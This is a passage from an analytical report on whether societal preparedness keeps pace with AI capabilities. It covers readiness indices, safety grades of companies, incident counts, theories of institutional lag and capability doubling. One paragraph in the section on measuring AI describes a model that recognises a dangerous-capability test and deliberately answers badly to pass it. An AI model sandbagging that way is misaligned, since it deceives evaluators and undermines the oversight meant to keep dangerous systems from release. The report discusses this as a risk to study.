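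Even an accurate adoption figure counts someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same as someone who works with AI all day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of total work hours. A free chatbot is also much easier to try than a computer was to buy in 1984. Their answer works well for productivity but less well for schools, where four in five American high school and college students use AI for their assignments. Schools have to deal with that use whether or not they have adopted AI themselves.

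Another reply is that AI agents need less reorganization than electric motors did, because an agent can use the same software and files as the employee beside it. The panel adds that new companies can build their work around AI from the start. The study by He and colleagues supports both sides. AI-written pull requests went from almost none to about 90% in roughly a year, a faster change than any factory owner could have made in 1900. But the doubling still took ten months at a company that was eager to change, and it required the company to hand much of its code review to machines. That was slow compared with the release of new models, but much faster than electrification, which took decades.

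The strongest objection to the argument is that some harms don't require widespread adoption. One capable group with access to a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the victims can include organizations that never adopted AI. The panel describes advanced models that found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system.

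Defenders can use the same ability. With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. But a fix protects only the computers that install it. A hospital that takes months to update its systems is exposed during those months. Slow organizations therefore give attackers more time, just as they delay the benefits of AI and much of its disruption.

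## What societal preparedness is and how it is measured

Societal preparedness is the ability of governments, firms and the public to measure, govern, absorb and recover from the effects of AI. A society can be good at some parts of this and bad at others. Take an AI agent that can break into hospital networks. A well-prepared society would have six things:

- **Measurement:** people outside the company that built the agent can test what it can do.
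- **Rules and enforcement:** a law says who is liable for an attack, and a regulator enforces it.
- **Expert staff:** the regulator employs people who understand the test results.
- **Company safety practice:** the developer checks the agent before release and limits who can use it.
- **Resilience:** the hospital can keep treating patients while its computers are down.
- **Support for workers, schools and the public:** nurses know how to spot a fake login page, and patients know where to find reliable news about the attack.

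None of the indices described below covers all six. They are meant to measure *P* and leave out *C*, the capabilities that society has to manage, so a country's score can rise every year while the gap between *C* and *P* grows.

### Readiness to use AI and readiness to manage its risks

Most country rankings mainly measure readiness to use AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024 with 2023 data, scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labor market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Even the regulation and ethics category mostly measures whether a country's laws suit digital business and whether its government is effective in general. A country could score well without a law on AI or anyone able to test a model.

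The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, comes closer to covering both kinds of readiness. Its 2025 edition ranks 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. Context.ph (2026) gives the Philippines' scores out of 100. The last column is an interpretation, since the index doesn't divide its pillars this way.

| Pillar | Philippines | Mainly shows readiness to |
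|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 84.5 | do both |
| Governance | 70.84 | manage risks |
| Public sector adoption | 69.17 | use AI |
| Resilience | 56.62 | manage risks |
| AI infrastructure | 48.11 | use AI |
| Development and diffusion | 42.46 | use AI |

The Philippines is fairly strong on rules for AI but weak on the computing power and business activity needed to use it widely. However, it scores much higher on public sector adoption than on resilience, so the government's use of AI is ahead of its risk management.

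The overall score does not show how a country's results differ across the pillars. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports an overall score of 57.76, which put the Philippines 49th. A plain average of the six pillars would be 61.95, so the index apparently gives more weight to the pillars on which the country does badly, and different weights could change its rank.

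Egypt came 51st with a total of 57.5, despite a perfect 100 for policy capacity. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia also scored 100 on that pillar. Like a saturated AI benchmark, the pillar can't show which of the four has the best policies. Egypt also rose 14 places in a year, but Oxford Insights changed its method for the 2025 edition, which may account for some of the rise.

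A high rank doesn't guarantee that a country will use AI well. South Korea ranked eighth. Stanford HAI reports that it introduced AI textbooks in primary schools in March 2025 and reversed course within months because parents and teachers objected.

Some official measures lack data on the countries where AI matters most. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* uses a survey of central governments to score how well prepared they are to use AI, but the United States and Germany did not take part. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, runs a readiness assessment that covers laws, infrastructure and education. The United States, China and much of Western Europe have not participated, perhaps because UNESCO designed it for countries at an earlier stage.

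### The ability to measure AI

The best current indicator of measurement capacity is probably how many developers publish results on shared safety tests. Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use. It found published results on more than two of these benchmarks for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, although nearly all the developers reported results on the main capability benchmarks. The other developers may also have tested for safety, since companies run internal tests, but outsiders can't use those tests to compare models.

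The United Nations panel contrasts this reliance on companies' own tests with the standardized, independent assessment that drugs and aircraft go through. Some laws require developers to disclose information, but beyond that a government mostly depends on the developer's goodwill.

Even with independent testers, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it scores badly on questions about making biological weapons. A model that recognizes the test and deliberately answers badly would pass despite its dangerous knowledge. The panel thinks a model could do this on a person's instructions or on its own. A high score would still be good evidence of danger, but a low score could mean either that the model is harmless or that it deliberately answered badly.

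One response is to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators can do this for a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than ordinary customers get.

Good tests are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (from contamination, for example), *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity. Suppose the noise is typically 2 points when *B* is 1. If *B* falls to 0.25, the noise grows to 8 points, and a 3-point lead that used to be informative no longer is.

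*B* falls as a benchmark saturates. Experts must write harder questions to replace those that have become too easy, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of this work rises faster and faster.

They also argue that private companies will spend too little on tests. Suppose a new set of questions would cost $100,000 to write and would be worth $300,000 to regulators, buyers and researchers. If the company that writes it can collect only a fifth of that value, it would lose $40,000.

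The argument about underinvestment is convincing and supports public funding for tests. The assumption about costs is weaker, because mathematics already has a supply of extremely hard unsolved problems, and a computer can check a formal proof. But there is no ready supply of questions for testing whether a model gives sound medical advice or would help someone build a weapon, so the assumption may hold in the areas where governments most need answers.

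### Rules, enforcement and expert staff

The broadest measure of rules is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and is based on researchers' answers to 1,862 questions. It gives separate scores for laws and policies, government actions, and the work of groups outside government. In Africa, for example, groups outside government were working to protect local languages and cultures in AI in 39% of countries, while 7% had a government program and 2% had a legal framework, according to Stanford HAI. The data are from November 2023 to February 2024, so they exclude nearly three years of new laws.

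The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) is newer and focuses on AI governance, but it covers only 40 countries. It has 43 indicators and draws on sources such as policy documents.

The number and wording of laws don't show whether they work. The United Nations panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and reported that they rarely include measures of real-world effectiveness. Some include no measures, and others include only counts of inputs such as money spent. A useful indicator would be the number of violations that a regulator found and got companies to fix.

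The panel also cites the United Nations' trade and development body as reporting that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are not engaged in the main discussions on AI governance. The number probably comes from a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory group, which counted countries that had joined none of seven international AI initiatives. If so, it partly reflects which countries were eligible to join, since the OECD's 2019 AI principles, for example, were open only to its members and a few partners.

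Taking part in such talks is also different from being prepared. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, yet both have government institutes that test advanced AI. Joining the talks may give a country more influence over international standards, but it wouldn't give the country more engineers.

No index has a good figure for expert staff. The nearest substitute is the number of countries with a working AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and advises the government. Stanford HAI lists five as fully operational, in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and reports that India and France have launched institutes. An institute with ten employees counts the same as one with several hundred, and the count doesn't show whether developers let the staff test models before release.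 The number of government employees who can test a frontier model without the developer's help would be more informative.

### Company safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than countries. The July edition covers nine of them, and a panel of independent experts assigns grades in six domains, using 37 indicators:

| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
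|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

The grades convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66, just short of the 2.7 for a B-, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies do much better at sharing information than at preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, in the reviewers' view, four leading companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

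The grades depend on what outsiders can see, so a careful but secretive company would probably get a worse grade than it deserves. The institute also surveys companies, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. A company that starts answering the survey gives the experts more practices to credit, so its grade could improve without any change in what it does.

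As eWeek notes, the grades don't certify that a model is safe in use. They also don't cover what happens when someone downloads an open model and removes its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer, since its stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks and in 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its priorities may explain why existential safety is one of the six domains. Someone more worried about discrimination or job losses would choose different domains.

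The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures only how much developers disclose. It scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about what went into a model, the model itself and what happens after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average fell partly because the 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three were below average. Without them the average would have been about 46, still well below 58. The 2025 edition also added new indicators, so even that comparison isn't exact. Developers probably did become less open, but by less than 18 points.

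### Resilience and the rise in recorded incidents

Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission, which keeps the quality fairly high but makes the database slow to update. Its coverage favors English-language media and well-known cases. The editors also keep adding incidents from past years, so the totals change.

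The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts show a sharp rise, but they don't measure the same thing.

A count like this is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that someone records

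If use grew by 25% and the share recorded grew by 24%, the count would rise by 55% even though AI had become no more dangerous to use. Total harm would still have risen by 25%, which matters to the hospitals and courts that deal with it.

Self-driving cars show how misleading a raw count can be. Stanford HAI reports that monthly crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States rose from roughly 10–25 in the early 2020s to often more than 80 in late 2024 and 2025, but companies also put many more of these cars on the road over that period. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over the same number of miles in the same areas. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the human benchmark was 198 crashes, and Waymo had 8. The data are Waymo's own, but favorable accounting alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

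There is no equivalent of miles driven for AI in general. The closest substitute is a McKinsey survey of organizations, which allows a rough estimate of incidents per organization. In both years, 8% of organizations reported at least one incident. Stanford HAI points out that many of these had more incidents than before, since the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. But the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. Counting each range at its midpoint, and "10 or more" as 10, gives the following:

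| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with an incident | 8% | 8% |
| Average number of incidents among them | about 4.1 | about 4.2 |
| Incidents per 100 organizations | about 33 | about 34 |
| Incidents in the public database | 233 | 362 |

By this estimate, incidents per organization hardly changed. If "10 or more" means 20 on average, they fell slightly. Organizations probably also used AI more in 2025, in which case incidents per use fell.

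That is some evidence against the idea that AI became more dangerous to use within organizations, but it does not cover harm outside them. In 2025, scammers used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him, and one woman nearly divorced her husband. No company would have listed this as its own incident, and the survey had no respondents in China.

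Even a perfect count of incidents would measure harm rather than resilience, which is the ability to limit harm and recover from it. The same survey measured resilience more directly by asking organizations that had incidents to rate their own response. The share that answered "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that answered "good" fell from 39% to 24%. These ratings come from a small part of the sample, and respondents may have begun to judge themselves more strictly. A drill in which a hospital or bank has to run without its AI systems for a day would be better evidence.

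### Schools, workers and public trust

Half of American middle and high schools have an AI policy, but this figure includes schools that simply ban AI. Of all schools, 28% allow AI in some circumstances and 22% don't allow it. Schools in wealthier and more urban areas are more likely to have a policy.

Stanford HAI describes the 6% figure for clear policies in two ways. In its list of main findings, 6% of teachers call their schools' policies clear, while in the education chapter, 6% of schools have "clear, comprehensive policies", according to teachers. The second version is stricter, because a policy can be clear without being comprehensive. It also seems to be a share of all schools, including those with no policy. If so, about 12% of existing policies meet the standard, though this estimate combines two different surveys. Students were more positive, with 36% calling their school's policy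 extremely clear, but 47% had wanted to use AI for schoolwork and weren't sure whether they were allowed to.

The indicators of workers' preparedness are even weaker. The IMF index includes labor market policies, but it can't show whether someone who loses a job to AI gets useful retraining. In the McKinsey survey, 59% of organizations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to using AI responsibly, up from 51% a year earlier. The increase could mean that training got worse, or that more organizations tried to use AI responsibly and found that their staff lacked the necessary knowledge.

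Public trust is easier to measure, but results differ between surveys. In 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share of any country, compared with 54% overall and 81% in Singapore. When the Pew Research Center asked about regulating AI effectively, 44% of Americans said they trusted their government to do so. The 13-point difference may come from the wording, the sample or the answer options.

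Trust is also a poor measure of competence. The United States has one of the few working safety institutes but the lowest trust in the Ipsos survey. Trust still affects how well a society copes in an emergency. When a fake video of an attack spreads during an election, an accurate government warning will help only if people believe it.

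## Why institutions respond slowly to new technology

The argument that AI is outpacing society depends on premise 4, that institutions change more slowly than AI does. There are four different explanations of why this might be true. People often conflate them, but an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that customs and laws usually trail behind machines. Ogburn called tools, houses and factories "material culture", and the customs, laws and policies that people use to deal with them "adaptive culture". A cultural lag is the time adaptive culture takes to catch up after material culture changes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

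1. Some customs and laws exist to help people cope with material conditions.
2. In modern times, material conditions change often, and they usually change first.
3. People take time to replace customs and laws, even ones that no longer work.
4. For a while, therefore, people live under old rules that fit the new conditions badly.

Ogburn's main example is industrial accidents in the United States. When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, serious accidents were fairly rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been careless. Railroads and factories made accidents common. But from about 1840, courts did not hold an employer liable if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt by a coworker's carelessness. The eventual solution was workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit over fault. Ogburn judged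 that the country needed it by 1850–1870. Most industrial states adopted it only in the five years to 1915, a lag of about half a century.

Ogburn also estimated how many people the lag affected. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand a year, 3,500 of them would have died at work in 1870, and about 300,000 workers would have died between 1870 and 1910. The figures are rough because nobody had counted the early accidents and Ogburn had to assume the later rate applied.

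The weak point is that the start date of a lag is a matter of judgment. Anyone can look up when a state passed its law, but 1850–1870 is a judgment about when the states should have acted. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, reports that critics attacked the idea as subjective. Calling a school's AI policy three years late likewise requires a judgment about when the policy was due.

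Lags can be real even though that objection makes them hard to measure. Germany introduced workers' compensation in the 1880s, about 30 years before most American states, though both had much the same machines, so the technology didn't determine the length of the delay. Ogburn attributed part of the delay to procedure, since many state legislatures met only every two years, and part to power, since injured workers didn't make the laws. An early review, *Social Change*, praised the account of lag but criticized Ogburn for treating culture as separate from human action. This criticism is fair, because laws become outdated when people don't change them, and employers had good reason to prefer the old ones.

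### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different problem in 1980:

1. To prevent a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology.
2. While the technology is new, people can change it but don't know enough about its effects.
3. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
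4. Attempts at control therefore tend to fail, either for lack of knowledge or for lack of power.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today the harms are obvious, but whole economies depend on cars. Collingridge wrote that by the time a technology's harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

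Even a legislature that could pass any law overnight would have faced the dilemma in 1908, because it wouldn't have known which law to pass.

Croy objects that most technologies fall between the two extremes. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908, and they could still influence its design. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests the dilemma against forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and finds the extreme version false. Control has worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, a new factory process may emit an old pollutant that regulators already know how to measure and limit. Regulators also limited car exhaust, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The article counts such late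 control as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

Some AI risks are familiar. A fake invoice, for instance, is the same fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the article also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, and two of them fit general-purpose AI fairly well: risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and risks from technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. For example, nobody could have predicted from a chatbot's design how students would use it for homework.

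Nuclear power and aviation are more encouraging cases. Experts struggled to predict rare disasters in both, yet safety has been good, partly because a small number of competent organizations run the dangerous equipment and build in several layers of protection. The comparison fits the training of frontier models, which only a handful of companies do, but it fits much less well for models that anyone can download.

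Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and keeping several options open. Croy replies that flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to predict harm, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. That seems right, but it supports combining flexibility with forecasting rather than giving up flexibility.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is specifically about law. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave a standard account of it in a book chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011):

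1. Science and technology are changing faster and faster.
2. Legislatures, agencies and courts are not speeding up, and some are slowing down.
3. A law written for one state of technology fits worse as the technology changes.
4. The gap between technology and law therefore grows.

Only this account implies that the gap keeps growing. Ogburn's argument would hold even if every lag were the same length.

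Each branch of government is slow for its own reasons. Legislatures can handle only a few of the issues before them, and after passing a law they may not return to it for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court. Judges follow precedent, and cases take years. In 2001, when an American appeals court ruled on Microsoft's treatment of its competitors, some of the conduct was six years old, and the court remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

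Marchant's best example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Lawmakers thought such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but courts refused to let agencies exempt trivial risks. Congress changed the law in 1996, 38 years after passing it.

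The clause is evidence for the pacing problem, but it also shows the risk of hurrying. An early rule can lock in a mistake, because lawmakers are also slow to correct bad laws. They can reduce this risk by leaving details to an agency that can revise them, though the agency may be slow as well.

The evidence for premise 2 is limited. Marchant offers cases and expert opinions rather than a measurement of how fast law changes, and notes that researchers disagree about how much rulemaking has slowed. But even if lawmaking isn't slowing down, the gap will still tend to grow if technology accelerates.

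A more damaging objection is that old law often covers new technology. Someone who clones a voice to steal money has committed fraud, even if no legislature has mentioned voice cloning. Courts didn't need an AI law to fine the lawyer who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liability and product safety law also apply to many new products. Premise 3 therefore fails as a general rule, because a ban on deception stays applicable far longer than a rule about one kind of device.

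But a law can cover a problem and still handle it badly, as Ogburn's example shows. Negligence law applied to factory accidents all along, but proving fault was too slow and too hard. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the injured workers received nothing, and insurers in the state paid on only about one reported injury in eight. Someone harmed by an AI system may have similar trouble proving fault, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

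### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It and the United Nations panel's report both describe the evidence dilemma:

1. Governments need good evidence to make good decisions about large risks.
2. AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects.
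3. Acting on weak evidence can produce useless or harmful rules.
4. Waiting for strong evidence can mean acting after the harm is done.
5. Governments therefore risk a serious mistake whenever they decide.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the panel behind the second, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, in which late action fails because the technology has become too hard to change. But late action on AI can fail even while the technology is still easy to change, because the harm has already happened or the evidence describes a model that nobody uses anymore.

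Delay is sometimes the better choice. Suppose a rule would cost $20 million and would completely prevent a harm that has a 30% chance of being real. A year of research would settle the question. Acting now costs $20 million either way. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary, and $20 million plus a year of harm if it is real. On average, waiting is cheaper as long as

0.3 × (*H* + 20) < 20

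where *H* is one year's harm in millions of dollars. That means any *H* below about $47 million. If businesses come to depend on the technology and the rule costs $40 million by next year, as Collingridge would expect, the limit drops to about $27 million.

Some slow responses may be sensible caution. But delay makes sense only if the harm during the wait is tolerable and somebody is collecting evidence. The first condition rules out delay for a danger that could kill thousands of people. The second matters because if a year passes and nobody learns anything, the government faces the same decision and the public has gone a year without added protection.

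Institutions can also take limited action when evidence is weak. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological and similar weapons. The companies couldn't prove that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out either, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). A company can loosen such safeguards much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

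Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who all work on the International AI Safety Report, wrote the article to explain why the team began issuing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first edition came out in January 2025, when reasoning models were new. Within months, every major developer was training them, and a yearly report could no longer keep up.

The first update put the top score on FrontierMath at about 25%. By the time the United Nations panel reported in July 2026, the top score was 88%. Frequent updates are better than a yearly snapshot, but they mainly speed up evidence gathering, and governments still have to act on the evidence.

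### From noticing a problem to enforcing a rule

A public response takes roughly six steps. People have to notice a problem, measure it, agree on what to do, pass a law or rule, hire staff to apply it, and enforce it. The response lag is the time from a capability's first appearance to a working response. The steps can overlap, but a delay in one can hold up the rest.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much damage a delay in installing a software fix can do. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many British hospitals hadn't installed it. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham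 House. Much of the paper is about what slows governments down on AI.

Institutions are slow to notice new AI capabilities because developers learn what their models can do before anyone else does. Developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and also a good one, because publishing a weakness in a system can help people exploit it.

Measuring AI performance takes computing power and expertise that governments mostly lack. In 2023 Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which was a lot by public standards. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud and data center companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the institute's two-year budget in about two hours. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because testing a model costs far less than building the data centers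 that run it. But the institute also has to compete with these companies for staff.

Rivalry makes international agreement hard. A company that delays a launch for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts its companies may fall behind another country. Both sides might prefer that everyone be careful, but neither wants to go first. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees little reason to limit its industry by treaty, while China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. Large summits haven't solved this. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted in February that the New Delhi summit would probably produce no meaningful international agreement. But rivalry is a weaker excuse for inaction at home, since a country doesn't need a rival's consent to regulate AI within its borders.

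Legislation gives companies a chance to lobby. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels reportedly grew by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. High spending doesn't prove that lobbying succeeds, and the European Union passed its AI Act despite the industry's efforts. Governments lobby too, and France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker requirements on the large general-purpose models covered by the act because they worried about competitiveness.

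The shortage of experts also makes staffing a permanent problem. An agency may borrow a few specialists from a university to write a rule, but it needs specialists on its own staff to apply the rule year after year.

Enforcement also depends on information that companies keep private. It is even harder for downloadable models, because once people have copies, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or take it back. A regulator therefore gains little by ordering the developer to stop.

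Public bodies can move quickly despite the pacing problem. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorized COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. They could act this fast because they already had expert staff, emergency powers and an accepted test, the randomized trial. Manufacturers also had a strong reason to hand over their data, since they couldn't sell a vaccine without approval.

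AI regulators have few of these advantages, so Premise 4 is more convincing as a claim about the obstacles AI presents than as a general law about institutions.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress on global AI rules may come only after a disaster. Binding rules would require the United States, China and the leading companies to make sacrifices, and in ordinary times each of them gains more by competing. A crisis can briefly make doing nothing worse for them than cooperating. The researchers don't welcome that prospect, but they advise preparing now because the opportunity would be short and governments would have to use whatever plans and institutions they already had.

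The paper's historical cases give the idea mixed support:

| Crisis | Lasting international rules | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Nuclear safety conventions | An international atomic agency already existed |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board, tougher capital rules for banks | Every major economy suffered at once, and central banks had the expertise and power to act |
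| WannaCry, 2017 | Very few | No international body had authority over such attacks |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Very few | Countries disputed its origins, politicized expert advice and competed for vaccines |

Two of the four crises, including the deadliest, led to little. The pandemic led to fast vaccine approvals within countries but hardly any binding rules between them. The paper also leaves out crises that people forgot because nothing came of them. The record supports the view that a crisis sometimes makes agreement possible, but not that it usually does.

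Countries can also agree on global rules without a sudden disaster forcing them to, as they did in 2016 when they decided to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Wilkinson and colleagues mention the deal because an American-led draft had been ready for years, which saved time once governments were willing to agree. The deal also counts against the strong claim that global rules must wait for a catastrophe, though Wilkinson and colleagues say only that they may have to.

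Whether an AI crisis would help governments cooperate probably depends on its form. If AI systems froze banks in every major economy on the same day, governments would have a shared problem and experienced financial regulators to work on it. If someone used AI to attack one country's power grid, governments might spend months arguing about who was responsible, and that country's rivals might see an advantage in doing nothing. Smaller steps may not need a crisis. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China, along with a channel for handling AI incidents. This happened without an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, though a dialogue doesn't bind either country to anything.

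## Whether the gap is widening

Capability and preparedness have no common unit of measurement, so anyone testing premise 5, that the gap is growing, must first define "growing."

Whether the gap is widening depends on the scale used to measure it. Experts could rate capability and preparedness on a common scale and measure the difference. If capability rose from 10 to 100 while preparedness rose from 2 to 20, the difference would grow from 8 to 80. But on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, both would rise by one step and the difference would stay the same. Real measures of AI differ in this way. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, while METR's time horizon keeps doubling. If society were always three years behind, the gap would stay at about 42 points on the index but keep doubling in hours of task length.

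The gap can also be measured as the number of months between a new AI capability and a working response to it. By this measure, the gap is widening if responses to later capabilities take longer than responses to earlier ones did. Dates are easy to check, although choosing the start date takes judgment, as it did for Ogburn. The weakness of this measure is that AI may change far more in one month now than it did in one month of 2019.

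The most informative option combines the two and asks how much AI improves while a response is under way.

### Capability growth during the lag

If capability doubles every *d* months and a response takes *L* months, then capability grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

before the response arrives. For *d*, the United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

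| Length of the response (*L*) | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

Suppose that when a legislature starts work on a law, AI can complete tasks that take a person an hour. Three years later, it can complete tasks that take a person about a week of full-time work if task length doubles every seven months, or about three months if it doubles every four. The two results differ by a factor of more than 14, so quoting either alone would be misleading.

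These numbers are large, but they don't mean that the gap is growing. Take a doubling time of six months and rules that always fit the AI of a year earlier:

| | AI can complete | Rules fit AI that can complete | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4-hour tasks | 1-hour tasks | 3 hours | 4 |
| In one year | 16-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 12 hours | 4 |
| In two years | 64-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | 48 hours | 4 |

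If the response lag *L* and the doubling time *d* stay constant, the difference doubles every *d* months and the ratio stays at 2^(*L*/*d*). The table therefore supports both the view that institutions are falling further behind and the view that they are keeping pace one year back. The ratio grows only if responses take longer or AI's doubling time shortens.

AI capability seems to be doubling faster, at least on software tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time was 196 days (6.4 months) for 2019 to 2025 and is about 3.6 months in its November 2026 update. At the earlier rate, capability would grow about 48-fold during a three-year institutional response. At the newer rate, it would grow about 102-fold even if institutions cut their response time by a third, to 24 months, so the gap would widen despite the faster response. To keep the growth at 48-fold, they would have to respond in about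 20 months.

Harm does not increase in proportion to a model's time horizon, though. A scammer who needs ten minutes' work on a fake invoice gains little from a model that can work for three months. Other harms jump sharply with a small improvement in capability. An agent that can complete nine of the ten steps in a break-in may achieve nothing, while the next model may be just enough better to take over the whole network.

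The formula also measures only how much AI has changed, not how badly an old rule fits. A broad rule, such as a ban on fraud, applies almost as well after AI changes as it did before.

### Dated responses

To estimate *L*, it helps to separate when someone announces a response, when it becomes legally binding, and when there is evidence that it works. Press coverage often confuses these dates. The table lists them separately for the main episodes up to early December 2026.

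| Response | Announcement | Legal force | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union rules for high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
| United Nations rules on autonomous weapons | November 2026, for work on a text | Undecided | None yet |
| US order on frontier models | June 2, 2026 | Binds agencies, not developers | Framework unpublished |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | Same day, lifted June 30 | One bypass mostly blocked |
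| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 | None | None yet |
| OpenAI's pauses and new safety rules | August to November 2026 | None | Known only from OpenAI |

By the strict definition of response lag, the clock stops only at the last column. Hardly any of these responses has got that far.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but its obligations take effect in stages, and the EU has since delayed some of them.

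| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| High-risk rules, original date | August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, new date | December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, new date | August 2028 | 87 |

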